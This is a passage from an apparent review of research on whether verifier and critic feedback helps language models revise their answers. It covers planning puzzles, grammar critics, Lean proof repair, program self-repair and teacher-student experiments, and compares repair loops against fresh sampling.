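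If GPT-4 did act on the true messages, the structure of the puzzle may explain why this wasn't enough. Recolouring one point to remove the reported clash can create another with a different neighbour, and the message doesn't indicate which colouring would work for the whole graph. Game of 24 has a similar problem. Given the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 proposed (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), and the verifier replied that this equals 15. The reply is accurate but gives little help in finding the solution 6 × 4 × 1 × 1.

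### Puzzles with no hidden facts

In all four domains, the original prompt contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. The Blocksworld prompt gives the rules for moving a block, the starting arrangement and the goal. The graph colouring prompt lists every connection. The verifier has the same facts as GPT-4 and differs only in applying the rules without mistakes. A careful enough generator could work out every verifier message from the prompt, which it could not do for the name of Nyskohus's club.

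The study is therefore better evidence about selection than about external knowledge. Resampling works well when the generator sometimes produces the right answer, as GPT-4 did within 15 attempts on 28 to 68 percent of the puzzles in three of the domains. Resampling would almost never find the 1-in-10,000 date in 15 attempts, but a message could include it.

GPT-4's scores are also a poor guide to how well language models can now plan. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models with feedback from VAL and reached up to 94 percent accuracy on standard planning tests.

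Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *GraphInstruct* and included one kind of task where knowledge of the world matters. They asked GPT-4o-mini to generate graphs that meet stated requirements, such as a number of points or a type of structure. A program checked each requirement. The score, from 0 to 1, combined the graph's validity, its fit to the instructions and its similarity to reference graphs.

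| Feedback over three rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| None, and no checking | 0.749 |
| Pass or fail | 0.795 |
| The category of requirement that failed | 0.802 |
| The requirement, with expected and actual values | 0.810 |

Pass-or-fail feedback accounts for 75 percent of the total gain, although Wei and colleagues say the richness of the feedback matters most. The two further steps toward richer feedback add 0.008 each, only slightly more than the 0.005 they treat as noise.

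On one level of the benchmark, models must generate graphs that resemble those of a real field, such as citation networks or molecules. Neither more detailed feedback nor more rounds helped, and the score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 across 24 combinations of the two. Putting three example graphs in the prompt raised it from 0.744 to 0.798. The checking program could test only the requirements, which the models' graphs mostly met already. It contained no information about what real citation networks look like, so more detailed messages from it could not supply any.

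Wei and colleagues attribute the low scores on this level mainly to a lack of textual similarity to the reference graphs. But they estimate that the best similarity any model achieved would add at most 0.022 to the score, less than half of what the examples added, so the examples must also have helped in some other way.

### A critic that has learned from reference corrections

The contrast is much sharper when the critic knows something the generator doesn't. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to review Chinese grammar corrections. To build the training data, they had a larger model compare flawed corrections with reference corrections from existing datasets and write critiques. They kept a critique only if a Qwen3-8B model following it produced the exact reference correction. The critic never receives a reference in training or in use, so whatever it learned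 from the references is in its weights.

They then tested it with an ordinary Qwen3-8B as the generator and one round of feedback. Precision is the share of the generator's edits that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the generator makes. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
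| Qwen3-8B without critic training | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained critic, right or wrong only | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 |

The same trained critic decides which drafts need revision, whether it sends a full critique or only a verdict. The choice of drafts therefore can't explain the 28-point difference in F0.5, which has to come from the text of the critique. The verdict alone prompted more edits, but many were wrong, and the overall score was slightly lower than without a critic.

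The critiques often contain the correction. In one training example, a sentence says that China can solve its uneven development "as long as" it develops its western regions, and a draft changes this to "need only". The critique explains that the sentence should express a necessary condition and suggests "only if". The generator then has little to do but insert the words. Such a critique is more like the retrieved passage about Adelaide City than VAL's messages about blocks, although the critic, unlike VAL, can be wrong.

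Chang and colleagues also tested a second generator, a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on grammar corrections from the same sources as the critic's training data. It scored 52.5 without any critic, higher than the ordinary generator scored with one. Adding the full critique raised its score by only 2.0 points, which indicates that the critique helps mostly by supplying knowledge the generator lacks.

Some of that material may be the reference writers' habits rather than grammar. A sentence often has several acceptable corrections, but the score counts only those in the reference. GPT-4o scored 22.7 on the related test set, which seems too low to reflect its command of Chinese. In one case, the critic repeatedly had the generator swap one acceptable phrase for another and then back again.

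*FormalRx* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a much smaller effect. The task is to translate maths problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where a statement can be valid code and still express the wrong problem. A trained checker returns the error's type and location and a proposed corrected statement, while another checker returns only that the translation is wrong. Over three rounds, the share of 100 problems with at least one correct translation rose from 42 percent to 49 percent with the detailed messages and to 44 percent with the verdict alone.

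The five-point gap may have causes other than the more detailed feedback. Because the two checkers reject different drafts, the generator wrote about 135 new sets of eight translations in the detailed condition and about 80 in the other. Some of the extra successes may come from the extra attempts, and others from the generator copying the proposed statement.

### A verifier that can see the drawing

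*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studies 100 requests to change a drawing written in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams in code. The generator works only from the code, the request and the feedback, while most of the verifiers can see the finished drawing. Models are bad at working out what a drawing looks like from its code, although the code determines it. Given the code for a picture of a shark, GPT-4 described an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 described a seagull. If the request is to remove the shark's teeth and the generator removes its fins, a verifier that sees the result can point out the mistake.

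Two of the verifiers are controls. One always returns the same message, that the change is missing and the generator should apply it. The other returns only a score for how closely the new drawing resembles the nearest one that human annotators judged perfect. The generators were Qwen3-VL-30B, which began with 20 to 24 perfect drawings, and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, which began with about 75.

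The constant message helped Qwen. With that message or the bare score, Qwen reached 28 to 30 perfect drawings, compared with 33 to 36 when Gemini described the faults. Roughly half of the gain therefore needed no information about the drawing. Qwen did about as well with its own feedback as with the constant message, so to help more, the verifier had to understand what was wrong with the drawing as well as see it.

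For Gemini, the constant message lowered the number of perfect drawings. It triggered a revision even when the drawing was already right, and because three-quarters of the first drafts were correct, revision could spoil many more drawings than it could fix. Detailed feedback added only a few perfect drawings. The bare score did best, with up to 85 perfect, because it stopped the loop on good drawings and let it continue on bad ones.

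That result is close to an oracle setting because the score relies on drawings that people had already approved for the same request. Reux and colleagues ran this verifier last, after annotators had judged the output of the others. A new request would have no approved drawings to use.

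## Error messages in program repair and theorem proving

A compiler or test suite can reject a program and also report what went wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether acting on such reports is worth the attempts it takes. They compared repairing failed programs with the simplest alternative, using the same number of attempts to write new ones.

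### Repairs against fresh programs

In Olausson and colleagues' procedure, a model writes several programs from a specification, and the system runs each one on the task's unit tests. If all of them fail, a model receives each program with its error message and explains the fault. The error message is either a compile or runtime error or an input that produced the wrong output. The programming model then writes a repair from the specification, the failed program, the error message and the explanation. Olausson and colleagues added the explanation because they considered such error messages too general to guide a repair.

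They call the result a *repair tree*. The specification is the root, the first programs branch from it, explanations branch from the programs, and repairs branch from the explanations. With P first programs, F explanations of each and R repairs per explanation, a full tree contains

P + P × F × R

programs. The fair comparison is with pass@k for a k of the same size. Ten programs with one explanation and one repair each make 20, so the baseline is pass@20. Half of that tree already consists of independent samples, so the comparison really sets ten repairs against ten more fresh programs. The count ignores the length of the explanations, but a second analysis that counted every generated token showed the same overall trends.

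Repair gave modest gains over fresh sampling. On APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 gained at most a relative 8 percent. On the easier HumanEval problems, the best gain was 10 percent for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 3 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34 percent on the hardest APPS problems but very little on APPS as a whole. With small budgets, repair often did no better than sampling and sometimes did worse.

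GPT-4 also did better on APPS with many first programs and few repairs of each. Ten first programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling, while two with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one close enough to correct to be repaired.

Better explanations helped much more. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained Code Llama's errors, or GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's, repair beat both fresh sampling and unaided self-repair at every budget. In a small study, replacing GPT-4's feedback on its own programs with feedback from human programmers raised the share of repairs that passed the tests from 33.3 to 52.6 percent. GPT-4 could evidently act on a good diagnosis more often than it could produce one. However, this result doesn't show how repair with human feedback compares with fresh sampling.

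### One failed proof, with and without its error

Li and Li separated the components of a repair prompt in Lean, where a proof that the checker accepts establishes the stated theorem. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in Lean proofs. They took problems from MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-level maths problems in formal notation, and kept only those that had seldom been solved in a single attempt.

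For each problem, they selected one failed proof by the model under test, along with the error it had produced. They then sampled four new proofs with each version of the prompt and counted the problems with at least one valid proof. Every version uses the same failed proof for a given problem, so none can do better merely because its failures are easier to repair.

| Prompt | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
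|---|---|---|
| The theorem alone | 15 | 29 |
| With the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| With the instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| … and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| … and the failed proof with its own error | 40 | 12 |
| … and the failed proof with a matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| … and the failed proof with a random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| … and the true error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
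| … and a matched wrong error, without the proof | 47 | 32 |
| … and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The wrong error messages come from other problems, either matched by type and length or picked at random. Thirty of the problems use notation that the current Lean library can't parse, so they can't be solved with any prompt. Leaving them out makes the effects about a fifth larger and changes none of the conclusions.

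Showing Qwen the failed proof lowered its count from 33 problems to 18, and adding the true error raised it to 40. Adding a matched wrong error instead raised it only to 27. That is 13 problems fewer than with the true error (7.8 percentage points, 95 percent interval 1.8 to 13.8), so a good part of the recovery depended on the message being about that particular proof.

Without the failed proof, the true error had no such advantage. The true error led to 41 solved problems, a matched wrong error to 47, and a random error to 39. Li and Li ran 16 further attempts per problem with the true and random errors, and estimated the true error's advantage over the random one at 1.7 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 5.6. The simplest reading is that the true error mostly offset harm done by the failed proof.

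This explains how one study can find error messages very useful while another finds repair a waste of effort. When Qwen was shown its failed proof, adding the error message let it solve 22 more problems. But it solved only 40 problems with the failed proof and the error, compared with 45 from the instruction alone. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the two prompts produced almost the same number of valid proofs, 106 and 110 out of 668. Still, repair clearly did no better than the instruction alone, and with DeepSeek-Prover it did much worse, solving 12 problems compared with 34.

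A weak baseline could easily hide this, as the first two rows of the table show. Adding one sentence that asks for a correct, complete proof raised Qwen's count from 15 to 45, although the sentence contains no mathematics or feedback. Putting random words in front of that sentence gave counts between 42 and 49. An experimenter who compared the full repair prompt with the theorem alone would have seen a rise from 15 to 40 and might well have attributed it to the compiler.

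The instruction also affected how much Qwen gained from the error. Without the instruction, the true error raised the count for the failed-proof prompt only from 23 to 28. Li and Li treat this interaction as exploratory because it remains significant under only the less strict of their two corrections for multiple comparisons.

### Copying the failed attempt

Copying is a likely cause of the damage. When the prompt included its failed proof, Qwen repeated that proof with no changes except to comments and spacing in 16.6 percent of new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8 percent. None of these copies could pass, because the checker had already rejected the original. Both prompts included a notice that the proof had failed.

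Li and Li then substituted a failed proof of a different theorem. Copying of the model's own failed proof fell to 0.6 percent for Qwen and 1.6 percent for DeepSeek-Prover, and the models recovered most of the lost problems (42 and 33 solved). The harm therefore comes mainly from the model's own attempt at the same theorem, rather than from a long prompt full of incorrect Lean.

It is less certain that copying is what lowers the success rate. With the true error, Qwen produced 35 fewer exact copies (76, down from 111) but 70 more valid proofs (106, up from 36), so at least half of the new valid proofs must have replaced something other than an exact copy. Near-copies, which share at least 90 percent of their text with the failed proof, didn't become rarer. Li and Li suggest that the error changed which proof steps Qwen tried but left the new proof about as similar to the old one overall.

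On problems whose failed proof used current syntax, Qwen copied almost as often as on the rest, but it lost hardly any problems by seeing the proof. Its success rate on those problems was already low, so there was little room for a loss. Still, the result fits the cautious view of Li and Li, who report that copying accompanies the damage but don't claim that it causes it.

### Outdated syntax and renamed lemmas

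Fifty of Qwen's 167 failed proofs were written in Lean 3, an older version of the language, which the Lean 4 checker rejects. In 48 of them, the error message reports `begin`, which opens a proof in Lean 3, as an unknown identifier. Most of the recovery comes from these cases.

| Prompt for Qwen | Lean 3 failures (50) | Other failures (117) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 31 | 14 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
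| Failed proof and a matched wrong error | 15 | 12 |
| Failed proof and its own error | 25 | 15 |

Of the 22 problems that Qwen recovered with the true error, 17 had a failed proof in Lean 3. Seeing the old proof made Qwen more likely to use Lean 3 again. Its new proofs for these problems contained `begin` 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent when the prompt had only the instruction and the notice. The fixed set of failures also came from an earlier screening run with unusually many Lean 3 proofs, so a fresh set of Qwen's failures would probably show a smaller recovery.

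The evidence suggests that the error prompted Qwen to recall what it knew rather than supplying external knowledge. Every prompt asked for Lean 4, and a message that `begin` is unknown doesn't contain the Lean 4 alternative. Qwen also solved 31 of the 50 problems from the instruction alone, so it could write suitable Lean 4 without any error message. The error did identify which part of the old proof to abandon, but Qwen already knew what to write instead.

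By contrast, 18 of DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs produced an error that flagged a lemma (a proved result that other proofs can cite) as unknown. All 18 names had been valid in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematical library, but its maintainers had since changed them. For example, `add_right_neg` is now `add_neg_cancel`. The error message doesn't include the new name, and a model trained on the older library may never have seen it.

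Showing the true error recovered none of those 18 problems. With the failed proof in the prompt, DeepSeek-Prover kept the rejected identifier in about nine out of ten new proofs. Qwen kept its rejected identifier in 70.6 percent of new proofs when it saw only the failed proof, and in 33.1 percent when it also saw the error. It looks as though an error message can elicit knowledge a model already has, but these problems required the message to supply knowledge the model lacked.

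However, eighteen problems can't explain all of DeepSeek-Prover's result. Most of the damage from showing the model a failed proof occurred on the other 119 problems, and even when given the true error, it copied the failed proof 53.8 percent of the time. Missing names may be a smaller obstacle than this tendency to copy. Adding each lemma's current name to the error would separate these explanations, because if the model still wrote the old name, the lack of the new one couldn't be the reason.

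### Sixty-four attempts and equal tokens

A single repair step might be too short to show what feedback can do, so Li and Li ran longer loops on 11 problems per model, with ten runs per condition and up to 64 attempts per run. The prompt contained the recent failed attempts, usually about the last 7 for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover, whose proofs are shorter. The table shows the percentage of runs that found a valid proof, except for fresh attempts, where it shows pass@64 estimated from 640 samples per problem.

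| What the prompt retained | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts with the instruction) | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Failed proofs | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong errors | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Errors alone | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Matched wrong errors alone | 57.3 | 81.8 |

Keeping failed proofs greatly reduced both models' performance. For Qwen, true error messages again recovered part of the loss, and their 23.6-point advantage over wrong ones is well beyond what chance would explain. Outdated syntax can't account for this advantage, because fewer than 1 percent of the failures in these runs were Lean 3 errors, and the advantage persisted in runs that hadn't begun with Lean 3. The concentration in the single-step experiment therefore partly reflects the set of failures that Li and Li fixed in advance. Error messages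 can also help Qwen with other faults, provided that its own failed proofs are already in context.

After four attempts, Qwen's loop with proofs and errors was level with fresh attempts at about 25 percent, but after 16 it was behind, at 36 percent to 46. Nearly two-thirds of its attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof, while a loop that kept only the errors produced no repeats. The final difference was −18.3 points, but with 11 problems the interval runs from −41.8 to +5.3, so Li and Li can't rule out that repair and fresh sampling do equally well. For DeepSeek-Prover, repair was clearly worse, by 50.7 points.

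Repair did not beat fresh sampling whether the budget was counted in attempts, total tokens or generated tokens. Counting attempts favors repair, because its prompts are much longer. On Qwen, a repair attempt with proofs and errors in the prompt used about 9,100 input tokens on average, against 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 total tokens each, repair trailed fresh sampling by 25.9 points on Qwen and 73.5 on DeepSeek-Prover. When only generated tokens were counted, repair matched fresh sampling on Qwen at a budget of 20,000 but still trailed on DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000.

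Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Qwen's errors-only loop used about 15 times the input tokens of 64 fresh attempts, yet at total budgets from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens it stayed within 9 points of fresh sampling. Li and Li advise discarding the failed proof, but their data don't settle whether the error is then worth keeping.

### Placebo-controlled studies of small code models

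Li and Li built on three studies of program repair from earlier in 2026. Verma tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+. Each model wrote one program per task and had up to eight retries if it failed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the end.

| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
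| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice of failure | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The test output contained the failing input, the expected value and the value the program had returned. It made no detectable difference compared with the bare notice, even though it had an unfair advantage, because the failing inputs came from the same tests that decided the score. A benefit of a point or two is still possible, since 378 tasks are too few to rule it out.

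With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the revise loop with test output scored 12.2 points higher than the first attempt but 6.1 points lower than fresh sampling. CRITIC's maths programs likewise did only slightly worse when the model couldn't see the interpreter's output.

When the prompt contained the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of the small code models' retries were also near-identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent for fresh sampling. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced this repetition somewhat, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh sampling. Adding two solved programs for other tasks to the original prompt had no measurable effect. As in the Lean experiments, the harm seems to come specifically from including the model's own failed attempt.

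Verma repeated the test with a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, and found that the penalty for showing a model its failed program was larger for weaker models. Across six configurations, the penalty correlated almost perfectly with the success rate of first attempts. Verma attributes this to the quality of the failed attempt, which the model stays close to. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because only failed tasks are retried, and weaker models fail more of them. Divided by the number of failed tasks, the penalty is about 17 percent for both the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and the much better Qwen 3B. The two configurations of Qwen 1.5B, which differ in numerical precision, are at about 14 and 18 percent. The penalty is lowest for the two largest models, at about 11 and 7 percent.

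İşcan did find that the content of the feedback had an effect. The first of two studies used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 task-model pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each condition allowed four new programs, and a program had to pass both the visible and the hidden tests to count as a success. The feedback listed up to six visible tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. The placebo replaced these tests with the same number of generic requirements.

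| What the prompt added to the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests alone | 15 |
| Failed program and generic requirements | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

The pattern is close to Qwen's in Lean. Including the failed program sharply lowered the number solved, and adding real test results brought it back to the level of fresh sampling but no higher. A follow-up condition that added only the instruction to write a corrected, different solution solved 23, so that instruction explains little of the drop. Unlike in Lean, failed tests without the program did worse than fresh sampling, solving 15 compared with 26. The reason isn't clear, since a list of inputs and expected outputs ought to make the task easier.

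The evidence that real test results help more than the placebo is weaker than the evidence that the failed program does damage. In a separate sample of 60 combinations, the advantage reversed, with one solved only with the real results and three only with the placebo. These counts are too small to overturn the main result, but they don't support it either.

Another exploratory result fits the suggestion by Olausson and colleagues that repair needs a nearly correct program. Prompting with the best earlier program and its failed tests solved ten more combinations than fresh sampling when that program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, but eight fewer when it had passed none. İşcan then ran new tests on the near misses, and the two strongest forms of feedback, the model's own near-miss program and a trace of its execution, only tied with their placebos.

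The second study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested whether error patterns learned from earlier failures could guide new attempts. On 40 difficult combinations, prompts with real patterns led to 10 programs that passed the visible tests, and prompts with the content removed led to 12. Training a small add-on to the model's weights on real error content gave 8 successes, the same as no training, and training it on errors assigned to the wrong tasks gave 10. İşcan points out that this doesn't prove real and placebo content equivalent, and 40 combinations are too few to prove it.

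These studies disagree about whether the content of an error message helps once a failed attempt is in the prompt. Differences in models, tasks and placebos could all contribute. Repair never clearly beat fresh sampling in any of the studies, and the same was true of most of the planning puzzles that Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4. But the models in these studies are all small by current standards, and none had special training in repair. Li and Li also cite a system by Requena and colleagues (2026) in which repeatedly refining proofs beat repeated fresh attempts. That system used frontier models, managed what stayed in the context and searched the Lean library, so it could find a renamed lemma as well as learn that the old name had failed.

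### Fifteen runs out of fifteen

A much stronger result for verifier messages comes from FORGE, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for writing safety-critical software. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Java program to control a robot or an underwater vehicle. FORGE translates the program into formal models and checks them with three tools:

- Dafny checks whether each operation does what its specification requires.
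- FDR4 searches the system's possible behavior for states in which it gets stuck or loops internally forever.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that every state has a way forward and that certain properties always hold.

When a check fails, FORGE traces the fault back to the Java code and adds a suggested fix to the next prompt. In five runs on each of three control programs, the loop always produced a version that passed every check, usually on the second draft and never later than the third. In a separate experiment, none of 30 single drafts passed.

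Picking the best of several fresh drafts would be unlikely to match this. The highest success rate consistent with 0 out of 30 is about 10 percent, and at that rate three fresh drafts would include a good one only 27 percent of the time. The messages also contain information that Claude could hardly work out from the requirements. For the ground robot, every draft used the name "clock", which is a reserved word in the formal tools. For the chemical detector, Isabelle rejected a final state with nothing left to do, and the suggested fix was to add an idle step. A Java programmer has no reason to expect either rule. Here the feedback seems to supply knowledge about the checking tools and often the repair as well, unlike the Lean errors.

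To test whether the verifiers' messages were responsible for the loop's success, Wei and colleagues ran 15 more loops in which Claude received only messages about compiling and translating the program. All 15 ended with a program that failed at least one verifier. They conclude that the loop succeeds because of verifier feedback rather than iteration alone.

However, this control removed both the content of the verifiers' messages and the signal that a draft had been rejected. Each loop therefore stopped as soon as the program compiled and translated, even if the hidden verifiers were rejecting it. Five runs stopped after the first draft and the other ten after the second, so the control also had fewer attempts, with 25 drafts in total compared with 33 in the full system.

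The runs that reached a second draft are more informative. In the full system, 12 of 15 second drafts passed every check, compared with none of 10 in the control. An extra draft alone was evidently not enough. But Claude wrote the control's second drafts to fix compiling and translation problems, without knowing that verification had failed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the suggested fixes from the effect of being told that verification failed.

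Two details in the records also weaken the contrast of 15 against none. In one successful run, the first draft had already passed all three verifiers and failed only a preliminary code check, so that run needed no correction from a verifier. In addition, none of the ten single drafts for the chemical detector compiled, although four of the five first drafts for the same program in the control compiled and translated without errors. The single drafts and the loops apparently began under different conditions, which makes 0 out of 30 a doubtful baseline for the loop.

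A better control would run the loop until every verifier accepts the program or the run reaches a draft limit, which would be the same in every condition. One group of runs would receive the suggested fixes, another only a notice that verification had failed, and a third the fixes suggested for a different program. If the notice were enough, Claude could probably find the faults by rereading its own code. The suggested fixes would probably work much better, though, because the rules can be as arbitrary as a reserved word in a tool Claude never sees.

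## Critics who know the answer, and whether the reviser uses what they say

FORGE's tools had knowledge that Claude lacked, and an experimenter can give a critic the same advantage on almost any task by showing it the reference answer. If the generator still fails, the critic's ignorance is unlikely to be the reason, so the experiment tests whether the generator uses the feedback. Success is harder to interpret, because the critic may have passed on the answer.

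### Ten attempts with and without a teacher

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how far models get by retrying alone before crediting any critic. They tested thirteen open-weight models with between one and 120 billion parameters. Each model served both as a *student*, which attempts the problem, and as a *teacher*, which comments on a failed attempt. They used four tasks:

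- Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems.
- Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.
- BBEH Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages, in which the solver has to infer the rules from examples.
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

A program checks every answer, and the loop ends at the first correct one or after ten attempts. Each teacher is instructed to identify the most important mistake without revealing the final answer. In the main experiment, the teachers don't have the reference answer, but they receive test results on Codeforces and, on ARC-AGI-1, a report on how the student's grid differs from the correct one.

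In the unguided condition, the prompt only asks the student to correct its previous solution. With self-written feedback, the student is its own teacher. The "best teacher" for each student is whichever of the thirteen models led to the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over the students, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

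| Task | Unguided retry | Self-written feedback | Best teacher | Retry gain as a share of best-teacher gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) | 56% |
| Codeforces | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) | 50% |

Retrying alone therefore accounts for about half of the gain. The teachers added only 16.2 of the 36.9 points gained on Omni-MATH, so crediting them with the whole rise would overstate their contribution by more than a factor of two.

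Even the 16.2 points may be an overestimate. Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which favors lucky scores. If all thirteen teachers were equally good, the highest score on 512 problems could still be three or four points above the average by chance. The baseline may also be too low, because the student's failed attempt stays in the prompt. In the Lean and Python experiments, showing a model its own failed attempt often made it do worse than starting afresh. Cupiał and colleagues did not test fresh attempts, so some of the teachers' benefit may only offset that harm.

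Self-written feedback helped some students and hurt others, which the averages obscure. On Omni-MATH, six students scored higher with it than with unguided retry, six scored lower and one scored the same. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4 to 62.9 percent, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8 to 61.5. On ARC-AGI-1, part of the apparent benefit comes from a mismatch between runs. Gemma 4 31B solved 53.3 percent of the puzzles on its first attempt in the self-feedback run but only 10.5 percent in the unguided run, although it had received no feedback in either. Without that model, the average advantage of self-written feedback falls from 8.7 points to about 5.

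### Why the student matters more than the teacher

Cupiał and colleagues paired each of thirteen students with each of thirteen teachers, giving 169 pairs on each task. The student's identity explains 80 to 96 percent of the variation in gain between pairs, and the teacher's explains 1 to 13 percent.

One reason is that a correct message doesn't help a student that can't carry out the correction. On ARC-AGI-1, none of the three Llama models solved more than 8 percent of the puzzles even with its best teacher, while Qwen3.5-27B went from about 13 to 76 percent. But these gains include whatever a student achieves by retrying without feedback, which accounts for much of the difference between students.

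Cupiał and colleagues conclude that Gemma 4 31B makes better use of feedback than GPT-OSS-120B, but most of the difference between their gains on the Codeforces problems came from retrying. Gemma solved 57.5 percent of the problems on its first attempt and 91.1 percent after ten attempts with feedback, averaged over all teachers. GPT-OSS went from 68.3 percent to about 81. Retrying without feedback raised Gemma's score by 27.1 points and GPT-OSS's by 9.4, so feedback added about 6.5 points for Gemma and 3.5 for GPT-OSS.

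Students still differ after this correction. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B gained 33.8 points more with the best teacher than with unguided retry, but GPT-OSS-120B gained only 0.7 more. The choice of teacher also matters, since the same student's final scores with the best and worst teachers differed by 9 to 16 points on average, depending on the task.

Good solvers were not always good teachers. Gemma 4 26B was the best Omni-MATH teacher for ten of the thirteen students, including GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma solved only about 24 percent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 55.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. That first score may understate Gemma's knowledge, since it reached 67.2 percent after ten attempts with its own feedback.

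### Giving the teacher the answer

In another experiment with the four Gemma models, Cupiał and colleagues varied what the teacher could see. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over all ten attempts, so a pair scores higher if it solves problems early.

| Task | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | 15.1 | 33.1 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3 | 32.8 | – |
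| Omni-MATH | 42.8 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| Codeforces | 54.7 | – | 55.6 |

Giving the teacher the answer made a large difference only on Linguini, where the share of puzzles solved by the tenth attempt rose from 19.5 to 46.3 percent. These puzzles were very hard for the Gemma models, so a teacher without the answer often could not give useful feedback. On Codeforces, the teacher already had the test results, and a correct program added little to them.

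On Omni-MATH, the full solution helped no more than the final answer. A worked solution ought to make the faulty step easier to find, but perhaps the final answer was usually enough, or perhaps the student couldn't use a more precise diagnosis.

### Answer leakage as apparently good criticism

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 42 and two students answer 41. One student's teacher explains that the student forgot to count an endpoint. The other's writes that the result should be one larger. Both students answer 42 on the next attempt, so an experimenter who measures feedback by the accuracy of the next draft will rate the two teachers equally. Over many problems, the second kind of teacher may rank higher, because adding one is easier than redoing a count, and that teacher's students will also appear to be excellent at using feedback.

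Cupiał and colleagues checked for this by having another language model judge whether each message revealed information that made the problem trivial. They ran this check on messages to one student, Gemma 4 26B, on Omni-MATH and Linguini. At most 5 percent of any teacher's messages revealed such information, and the rate was lower when the teacher had no reference.

A student that keeps failing receives nine messages. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Most teachers leaked in less than 5 percent of their messages, but the audit can't rule out that leaks caused a good part of the 26.8-point rise on Linguini.

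A teacher can also give an answer away without having been shown it. In one ARC-AGI-1 example, the solution is four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, and the student had flipped some copies instead of rotating them. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, had no reference answer but replied with the exact rotation for each arm of the cross. This diagnosed the mistake accurately, but it also nearly gave the solution, since the student then only had to draw the grid.

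Leakage of this kind spoils a test of reasoning, but feedback on a factual question often has to be either a vague hint or close to the answer itself. "It wasn't Odd Grenland" rules out one football club among thousands, while "the club plays in Adelaide" nearly gives the answer. If a verifier has looked up Nyskohus's career, forbidding it to name Adelaide City would keep out the knowledge that the search was meant to bring in.

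### Ten rounds of feedback from a critic with the answer

*Feedback Friction* tests whether models use feedback from critics that have the answer but may not reveal it. A model attempts a question, receives feedback if it is wrong, and tries again, with up to ten rounds and all earlier attempts in the prompt. The study compares three kinds of feedback:

- A binary message that the answer is wrong.
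- A critique that the model writes of its own attempt after seeing the correct answer.
- A critique by GPT-4.1 mini, which also sees the correct answer.

Both kinds of critic also receive a worked solution when the dataset has one. They are told to explain the error without revealing the answer. If they reveal it anyway, a filter replaces it with the word "masked" in brackets. The filter hides the letter of the correct option for multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer for TriviaQA. It leaves the intermediate steps of most maths solutions in place.

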